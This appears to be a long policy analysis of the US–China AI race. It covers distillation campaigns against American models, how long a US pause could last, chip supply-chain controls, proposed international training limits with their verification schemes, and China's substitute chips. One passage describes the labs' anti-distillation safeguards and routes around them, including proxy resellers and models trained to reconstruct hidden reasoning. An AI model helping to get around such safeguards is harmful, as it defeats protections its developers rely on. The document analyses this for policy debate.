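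A single release can change the measured gap between Chinese and American models, so conclusions about the gap depend on when it is measured. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released newer models.

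In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure how far a follower lags the leader. The usual, backward-looking measure is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking measure is the time the follower will need to reach where the leader is now, which is also how long the leader will stay ahead if it stops.

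Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a follower would need about seven months to close the 8-point gap if the frontier stopped moving, although it had been only four months behind.

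All these figures date models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese labs rush theirs out, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. That puts about nine months between an American company having a capability and a Chinese company matching it. The two-month adjustment is one analyst's judgement, and it would be smaller if Alex Stamos is right to suspect that China has strong models it hasn't shown anyone.

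### How much of the gap copying closes

To measure how much American developers help Chinese ones, analysts have to estimate how far behind the Chinese developers would be without that help. IFP estimated this from compute, as ChinaTalk reports. The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months.

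Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio accounts for 3.25 months of the lead. IFP estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, using DeepSeek's distillation experiments among other evidence. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measured.

ChinaTalk adds those 6.5 months to the observed lag of six or seven and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. This figure uses IFP's estimate of what distillation is worth, so it isn't an independent check on IFP's 13 months. ChinaTalk suspects that following helps China somewhat more than this, since China also benefits from second-hand data, stolen secrets and proven methods. If the two months for unreleased models are added, the lead without copying would be 15 or 16 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* repeats the 16-fold ratio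 and the lag of six and a half months for a general audience but adds no evidence for them.

In its August 2026 recommendations, IFP instead gave a tenfold advantage in compute and a lead of eight months, which would grow by about seven months if American companies could stop distillation. It attributes the seven-month figure to an American industry estimate. The smaller advantage in compute thus goes with a longer lead, so the estimates differ on how many months of lead a given advantage in compute provides.

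| Estimate | US compute advantage | Lead without distillation | Value of one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, as ChinaTalk reports it | 16× | 13 months | 3.25 months |
| IFP, August 2026 | 10× | 15 months | 4.5 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10× | 12–24 months | 3.6–7.2 months |

Alexander doesn't separate out distillation, so his row is only roughly comparable. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap, which the newspaper put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation, which implies a gap of under a year. Estimates of how far behind China would be without copying range from about six months to two years, with several near 13 months.

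The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* offers a way to check this. It estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. One way of averaging the data gives 60-fold and another gives 16-fold, and the paper settles on about 20-fold for the coming year. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute needs a 16-fold fall to match the leader's existing capabilities, which takes about 8 months at the 60-fold rate, 12 at the 16-fold rate and 11 at the 20-fold rate. But some of this improvement probably comes from the leaders' discoveries and from distillation, so it might slow down if the leaders stopped.

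The AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The year is a judgement, given without a calculation, but the other figures make it plausible. If every American lab stopped training today, Chinese developers could keep distilling the models already on sale, but they would lose the stronger models due in the following months and whatever methods those models revealed. They would therefore probably need more than the seven months they need now, but less than the 13 or 14 they would need with no help.

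If China takes a year to catch up, leakage is substantially negative. Suppose China would have reached today's American level in seven months without a halt, but takes twelve months when the United States halts for twelve. The halt has delayed China by five months, so leakage is −5/12, or about −42%. If China would have taken four or eight months without a halt, the ends of the group's range, leakage is −67% or −33%.

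### The campaigns of 2026 and the attempt to stop them

In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. By September, Anthropic had reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million of them to a single campaign by Alibaba. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models.

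Much of this copying concerned programming. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the February report and concentrated on agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. Alibaba's campaign targeted software engineering and other long tasks. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have borrowed most in programming and are closest to the Americans there. Models also need this skill to help build their successors, so diffusion may be strongest in the area that most worries people who want to pace AI research.

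A large number of messages doesn't prove a large gain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reviewed the uses of Claude that Anthropic attributed to the three companies in its February report, and judged their likely impact "very mixed". Most distillation is routine cleaning of existing data, which several companies' models can do. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, not from distillation.

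The effect of stopping the copying is better evidence than the number of messages. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, run programs that flag attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that users send back to the model. Anthropic has also begun to charge for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. It says early evidence suggests the measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and Hindustan Times reports that they might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%.

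Some Chinese releases have since been delayed. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but didn't. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the safeguards in part, and reports that the safeguards have also slowed Moonshot. This is more direct evidence of dependence than any calculation from compute, but it comes from anonymous sources and covers two companies over a few months.

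Washington also restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres on 19 November, and from then on the effects of that restriction are hard to separate from those of the measures against distillation. In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests telling them apart by which releases are delayed. Measures against distillation should soon affect post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and so delay intermediate releases. A shortage of compute should mainly affect the large initial training runs behind flagship models. Z.ai still released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, in late November, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

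The safeguards may not last. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training on these reconstructions greatly improved other models. In programming, hiding the reasoning offers less protection, because the customer still sees every file the model edits and every test it runs.

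If the safeguards against distillation last, they will lengthen the American lead. Anthropic estimates that ending distillation and tightening chip controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But the safeguards also create a problem for people who want the United States to slow down, because a Chinese developer that no longer copies American models has less to lose when those models stop improving. Hindustan Times suggests that American labs may come to regret ending the copying for this reason. On the figures above, a halted United States would stay ahead for about a year if copying continued and about 13 months if it had ended long before, so ending it may make little difference to how long a full pause could last. A policy of only delaying releases would lose most of its benefit if copying ended, because it works by withholding material that others want to copy.

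### Limits on inputs and delayed release

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might act. In the first, the government limits what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate that research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose much of its lead, but probably not all of it.

The effect depends heavily on the size of the limit. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one, so a company that gives up half its research compute loses only the time one doubling takes, which is 3.25 months at IFP's rate. The table applies that rate to cuts by all the leading American labs and shows their resulting lead under two assumptions: that distillation closes half of the lead that compute provides, or that it always closes 6.5 months of it.

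| Research compute given up | US advantage left | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if it recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16× | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8× | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Three-quarters | 4× | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | 0 |

Recovering half the gap is more realistic, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Even so, the deeper cuts some people want would leave little of the lead. The AI Futures Project suggests that once AI can fully automate programming, companies might have to devote 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to published safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable, although the group assumes the safety work would contribute about as much again, for an effective total of about 10%. If the labs now spend half their compute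 on research, this is a fivefold cut. America's 16-fold compute advantage would fall to about threefold, which would give it a lead of 5.5 months from compute alone and less than three months after distillation. The lead would shrink gradually as the smaller budgets took effect, and the group intends such measures to be temporary unless other countries join.

A limit on automated research has a different weakness. The AI Futures Project's version would bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models match American ones about nine months after the Americans finish them, so Chinese researchers could use homegrown models about as good as those their American rivals were allowed to use. They could do even better with access to the newest American models. The rule would hold back only the companies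 that built those models, unless sellers could reliably keep foreign AI researchers from using them.

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, developers delay releases but continue development at full speed. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. At present, an American developer might finish a model in January and release it in March, and a Chinese company would match it in October. If the American developer held the model until September instead, Chinese developers would have six months less to learn from it.

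If Chinese progress depended entirely on access to new American models, the date when Chinese developers match the American model would also slip by six months, from October to the following April. If it didn't depend on access at all, they would still match it in October. ChinaTalk estimates that following closely is worth 6.5 months or a little more, which suggests a date near April. Its estimates also imply that a delay of much more than six months would hold Chinese developers back hardly any further, because by then they would have got there by themselves.

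With the September release, the public would see a Chinese model one to seven months after the American one, even though the American company had the capability nine to fifteen months before the Chinese did. Politicians who judged the race by published models might conclude that the delay was making the US lose. The strongest models would exist only inside a few companies. IFP considers a growing gap between internal and public models dangerous in itself, because it concentrates power in whichever company has the stronger models.

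Governments could combine the two approaches. Cutting research compute would shorten the lead, and delaying releases would deny followers some of what they use to catch up. Both would cost American companies money, but ChinaTalk doubts that the lost revenue would necessarily go to Chinese labs.

### Objections to the view

ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates vary a good deal. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that Chinese models have trailed by a consistent few months since early 2025, and argues that copying explains this better than independent invention. But a steady ratio of compute would also produce a steady lag, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the progress comes from copying.

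The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, however. If copying were worth only two months, the United States would still stay ahead for seven to nine months after halting. Nearly all of that time would come from the existing American lead and very little from the followers' dependence on copying, which would weaken the case for a long unilateral pause but not for a short one.

*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on a frontier model's outputs gives a follower an efficient start in reasoning, but denies that this is the main source of Chinese progress. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, and DeepSeek has invented efficiency techniques that American labs also value. ChinaTalk replies that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, and that there is little reason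 to expect labs with less compute to find better methods faster.

ByteDance chose to stop distilling other developers' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July about the policy and acknowledged that it was making the company fall behind. The admission was against his interest, and he knows what the company was gaining from distillation. ByteDance's choice also suggests how trailing developers might end their dependence on the leaders' models. The company earns enough elsewhere to accept inferior models while it builds up its own research. A long American pause would give poorer companies a reason to do the same, since they would have fewer new models to copy.

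If a Chinese developer caught up with the United States during a halt in US training, it would no longer have a leader to learn from or to trail. Zhang reportedly thinks distillation can keep closing the gap but makes it difficult to "truly surpass" the frontier. AI Under Heaven compares this with the Soviet Union, which copied American chips and remained in second place. Some Chinese researchers add that developers who rely on distillation won't have the sophisticated infrastructure that AI may need to build its own successors.

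These are reasons to expect slower progress once the two countries are level, but they don't show that progress would stop. The Soviet Union was copying an industry that kept advancing, whereas a follower making even slow progress can overtake a leader that has stopped.

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States would resume training before China caught up. American labs would still have far more chips, so they could probably pull ahead again. But officials would have to agree beforehand on how small a lead is too small, and they would have to notice in time that China was that close, which is hard if Chinese companies start keeping their best models secret. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by GovAI researcher Zilan Qian, reports that several people in Washington wanted a larger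 lead first so that the country could pace itself more comfortably. None of them had a clear answer when asked how large it would have to be.

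## The view that only limits on chips worldwide prevent entry

By the estimates above, the United States could stop frontier training for six months to a little over a year before China caught up. Some researchers conclude that a country slowing down alone, or with a few partners, can only gain time, because any capable developer left unrestricted will eventually catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think an American pause would gain about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years.

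Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could plausibly cause human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to build it safely. If they are right, how careful an entrant is hardly matters. A few extra months also help little if the safety problem takes decades to solve. People who think careful developers could manage the risk have more reason to value a short delay and less reason to accept a worldwide ban.

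The idea predates the 2026 dispute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Later proposals cover enforcement in much more detail, and most of that enforcement depends on only a few companies being able to make AI chips.

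### The few companies that make AI chips

A company such as Nvidia in the United States or Huawei in China designs the chip. A factory, known as a fab, then builds it in layers on a disc of silicon, printing the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the economist Barry Eichengreen and his Berkeley colleagues William Fithian and Wesley Holliday write that ASML is the only maker of the machines for this step, that it gets the mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, and that it ships each machine in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan make almost all advanced logic, the circuits that do the arithmetic.

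An AI chip's logic circuits work faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, so the chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. Another plant then joins the memory and the logic in one package. TSMC dominates this step as well, and according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, no alternative matches its scale or its yield, the share of units that work. Earlier in the supply chain, refined rare earths and high-purity quartz come from only a few places.

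Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a handful of sites and follow each one to its buyer. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Frontier chip fabs are too large and complex to keep secret today. Fithian told Nautilus that China has probably come closest to having the whole supply chain in one country, but it can build only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs foreign components.

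Most of the companies in the supply chain are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security. The United States can therefore use the chain easily, but China would find it hard to trust, so an agreement between the two would have to give China some say in controlling it. Controlling production also doesn't affect chips that companies have already sold.

### What the main designs would forbid

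Scher and colleagues' agreement would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is far below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit to train, and Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit. People could keep using existing models above the limit but couldn't train new ones.

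Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. *AI breakout time* gives another reason, using a term from nuclear diplomacy for how long a country would need to build a bomb if it abandoned its commitments. Today's models already speed up work on their successors, so if a pause begins at a higher level of capability, anyone who breaks it has better tools and less progress left to make before building a dangerous model.

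No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. The limit on unmonitored chips is therefore roughly consistent with the limits on training, as long as nobody links many small clusters.

The hardwired pause, the October 2026 proposal to stop making training chips, would change the hardware. Inference leaves a model's weights unchanged, so a manufacturer can build a fast inference chip that restricts the operations needed to update them. In the strictest version, the factory builds the weights of one approved model into the circuit. Chips with built-in weights already exist, but few customers want them while developers replace frontier models so quickly, a drawback that a pause would remove.

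The hardwired pause would replace chips that can train frontier models with inference-only chips. A smuggler couldn't use the new chips to train a frontier model, as David Krueger, one of the proposal's authors, points out in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026). The agreement would therefore depend less on inspection as the old chips were replaced. Scher and colleagues would leave training-capable chips in monitored data centres, and they acknowledge that a country that broke their agreement might then build superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. The hardwired pause would provide some of that protection while still letting people use existing models. It could also let scientists use training-capable chips for declared research at internationally governed sites.

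The third design allows training to continue. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which a deal called Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. American and Chinese companies train in data centres that both governments monitor, under a capability limit that the governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at models roughly as capable as the most gifted humans and use those models to work on alignment.

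Plan A would also make research at frontier training centres public and let several companies in several countries reach similar levels, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Catching up, which a one-sided pause has to prevent, is therefore part of the plan as long as everyone stays below the limit.

| Design | Forbidden | Still allowed | Intended length |
|---|---|---|---|
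| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Existing models and smaller training runs | Potentially decades |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Approved models on inference-only chips | About ten years, perhaps longer |
| Plan A | Training above a shared, rising limit | Training in monitored data centres | Until about 2040 |

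### Finding and monitoring existing chips

All three designs require governments to find most of the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also argue that tracking only new chips isn't enough, even if these soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

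Investigators could combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Fithian adds tax records, because a business that failed to declare $10 million of computers would lose large deductions.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, as Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Krueger says that he and his co-authors put the figure above 99.9%. The first estimate leaves at least 15 times as many chips untraced as the second. Suppose a country has 2 million H100-equivalents, an invented figure. If it hid 1.5% of them, it would have 30,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 97 days. If it hid 0.1%, it would have 2,000, which would need about four years for the same run.

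A run of that size would still fall well short of the frontier. Fithian says that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. Both tracing estimates come from people proposing a deal, and no government has tried such a census.

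Once governments had found the chips, they would move them to approved data centres and let in the other side's inspectors. The inspectors would mainly check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They would need physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do part of this work, which would reduce the number of visits and the exposure of commercial secrets. Alexander thinks the necessary technology could be ready in one to two years.

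An agreement that also restricts research needs further checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an automated review of the code on monitored chips. The review would confirm that developers used only known or harmless algorithms, without revealing the code to rivals. Other software could detect a model being used for forbidden research. But these checks work only on chips that inspectors know about, and running a finished model takes relatively few chips.

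If the two sides trusted none of these tools, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. This would be a last resort, because nobody could then use existing models.

### Countries that do not join

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out couldn't buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could take further steps to disrupt the project. In an extreme case, that might mean military force, as Barnett (2026) says openly in *The Closing Window*.

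An embargo would work best against a country with few chips and no fabs, less well against one that had stockpiled chips, and much less well against a great power. The hardwired pause paper covers only a case in which the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can confirm that the other has. Holliday says the United States could pause alone for a time, which might get China interested. Fithian thinks that if either country openly refused, the other could slow it down a lot, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

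The countries that host ASML, Zeiss, TSMC and the memory makers would have to cooperate too. They would give up less under the hardwired pause than under a shutdown, because their factories could keep running by making inference-only chips.

Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but they would have little real say. Alexander doesn't think their participation is strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI by itself. Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A calls worldwide participation "surprisingly easy" and so assumes away another set of political conflicts.

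Plan A also has an unusual provision for the collapse of the deal. Each side could destroy the computing capacity that the other had added since the deal began, so that neither could use it in a renewed race. One method is a kill switch held by the rival. Another is to put data centres within the rival's reach, such as Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. The provision would reduce the overhang from chips built during the deal.

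Friedman doubts this would be stable. Some nuclear weapons can survive a first strike, so a government can wait to be sure it is under attack. Data centres built to be vulnerable would give both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis, or to act on a false alarm. A mistake would destroy expensive equipment rather than cities, but a government that had just lost most of its computing capacity might retaliate against more than data centres.

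Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A describes surveillance and mutual destruction in detail but contains no procedures for making decisions. This matters most for the shared limit. If the United States thought a new model was safe enough to justify raising the limit and China disagreed, they would need a way to settle the dispute without ending the deal. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council, initially with only the United States and China as members, but a two-member council can also deadlock.

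### How long the limits could last

Chip limits weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. With 2025 methods, sixteen H100s would need about 2,500 years to train a model like Grok 4. After seven years of improvement at that rate, they would need just over a year. At 60-fold a year, the highest estimate Barnett cites, the same improvement would take less than two years.

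For this reason Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could verify the ban through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. The ban would also guard against sudden jumps in training efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2.

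One reader of Plan A objected that researchers would probably publish a method efficient enough to make limits on giant data centres useless, and wanted penalties for sharing such ideas. Someone on the plan's side replied that Plan A already includes significant attempts to slow research on algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which one of its authors said might even be better.

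These designs also differ on what should end the limits. Scher and colleagues would keep them until alignment researchers had a multi-year record of solving the problems they faced, and until experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions has a measurable test, so a government that wanted to resume development could claim to have met them.

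Plan A has a deadline because its authors expect the agreement to fail eventually. Alexander notes that the START nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the problem mathematically, and in one example cooperation lasts 18.9 months. The longer a pause lasts, the more a hidden project could achieve and the less hardware a dangerous model would need. Alexander therefore wants the two countries to finish the safety work within a decade or two.

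They would do this with the help of AI at the level of human genius, confined to guarded data centres. Scher and colleagues consider relying on such help an irresponsible gamble, because early systems of this kind may not be aligned and may not solve the problem quickly. Much of the disagreement about how long to pause is about whether researchers can get trustworthy safety work from AI that they don't fully trust.

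### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments that see no need for limits today could still impose them later. He identifies 15 developments that would make this harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
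| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production | Owners defeat chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Cheaper training methods; new approaches that need less compute or gain more from inference | Training spread over small clusters; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can run without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

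A government that refuses inspections can change its mind if it becomes frightened, but by then it may be too late to prevent the danger. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove to other countries that every copy is gone. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Governments would therefore have to monitor every cluster, however small, that could run a hidden copy.

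Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a catastrophic one. Amodei said in September that AI was already helping to build its own successors, which suggests that developers may be close to that point or already past it.

Barnett recommends measures much milder than a pause. Governments would require new chips to report their location securely, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection. They would also fund monitoring technology and make developers report what their models can do. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their large data centres are.

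He admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, so he argues that governments should act early. The same uncertainty could justify almost any restriction at any time, so his case is much stronger for these measures, which are fairly light, than for an immediate halt.

### Objections to the agreements

Critics of Plan A said that tracking chips would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, comparing them to people in Silicon Valley who insist that only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary regulation. He has a good case about chips, because few private individuals own half a million dollars' worth of them.

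The objection has more force against the research ban. Governments would have to track and interview people about their work, and Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could misuse these powers. They reply that an unrestricted race could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and they suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards. The ban is also meant to prevent more intrusive monitoring. If research continued and training came to need little enough compute, governments would have to monitor home computers to keep the limits working, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable.

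A pause would also protect the companies that already have frontier models, since no one could train a better model. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

The most serious obstacle is that neither government has agreed to stop. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and proposed starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep mistrust. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that leaders who expect to deal with each other repeatedly have a reason not to cheat, because cheating for a small gain now could end the whole agreement later. They add that policymakers in both countries may lack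 the patience to sustain the agreement.

The US and Chinese governments' positions were far apart in September 2026. On the weekend Trump rejected a slowdown, Xi Jinping used a summit in New Delhi to promote a Chinese-led network for open-source AI in developing countries, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

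Later that month, after a summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should be "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

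None of these reported commitments limits training or chip production, or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. The dialogue and the incident channel are closer to the transparency measures that Scher and colleagues would start with.

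## Can other chips replace the restricted ones?

No government has tried an international limit on training, but US export controls have restricted which AI chips Chinese developers can buy since October 2022. Those developers' efforts to manage without the best chips are the closest thing to an experiment on hardware substitution. The results are hard to interpret because the United States changed the rules nearly every year and enforced them unevenly, and because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

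### Four years of changing rules

The first rule limited chips' arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of the links between them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its unrestricted chips but had slower links. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them before the United States banned both in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the company's H200 but plenty of memory bandwidth, so it was slow at training but good at inference. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States imposed a licence requirement in April 2025.

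After that, China began to refuse chips that the US was willing to sell. Trump lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 he allowed sales of the much faster H200. Chinese companies could order it only several months later, and only for specific institutions and applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

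The controls also cover what Chinese factories need to make their own chips. China has been unable to buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines since 2019, and in December 2024 the United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

### Why one chip is a poor substitute for another in training

A training run takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a developer whose chips are half as fast needs twice as many of them or twice as long. A rich country could make up for lower speed by buying more chips, but chips also differ in memory, and a chip can't calculate faster than its memory supplies it with data. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that trained a large model on Chinese chips, said memory was its main bottleneck.

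The links between chips matter more in training than in inference, because thousands of chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results. One slow or broken machine can delay all the others. Nvidia joins 72 chips in a rack where any chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix system has 384 chips, and its newest system connects up to 8,192. According to Epoch AI, Huawei can't maintain full speed between all the chips at that size, so performance depends on how well the software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well this works.

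Software is another obstacle. Developers have spent many years building and debugging software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running large models on Huawei's Ascend chips, describes a separate, fast-changing codebase that supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, with support varying by version. Training is harder still. A carefully tuned run on about 6,000 Ascend processors used 30% of their theoretical speed, whereas a large run on H100s might reach 40%. At those rates, a chip with half the H100's theoretical speed would do about three-eighths of its training work, before any time lost to breakdowns.

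Chips' energy use is less of an obstacle in China than it would be elsewhere. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, uses about three times as much energy per word fragment generated as its successor, the 950DT. Anthropic's head of national security told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Inefficient chips raise Chinese developers' costs, but a lack of electricity is unlikely to stop them.

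The last difference is manufacturing yield. SMIC, China's leading chip factory, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older equipment. This lowers yield and raises the cost of each chip. Yield falls most for large chips, because defects are scattered roughly at random across the silicon. With D defects per square centimetre, the chance that a piece of area A has none is roughly e^(−DA). If D were 0.2, an invented figure, 26% of 6.65 cm² pieces would have no defects, compared with 45% of 4 cm² pieces. Huawei reduced the area by almost exactly this much between the 910C and the 950 series, probably to improve yield, and gave up some computing power per chip.

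### Huawei's best chip against Nvidia's

Huawei's strongest chip is the Ascend 950DT, which it scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. The table compares it with Nvidia's B300. Both speeds are in petaflops (10^15 operations a second) for 4-bit numbers, the least precise format in common use.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops | 6.75× |
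| Memory | 144 GB | About 288 GB | 2× |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB a second | 8 TB a second | 2× |
| Price | About $20,000 (assumed) | About $40,000 | |
| Inference in practice | | | About 3× |
| Training in practice | | | 8–10× |

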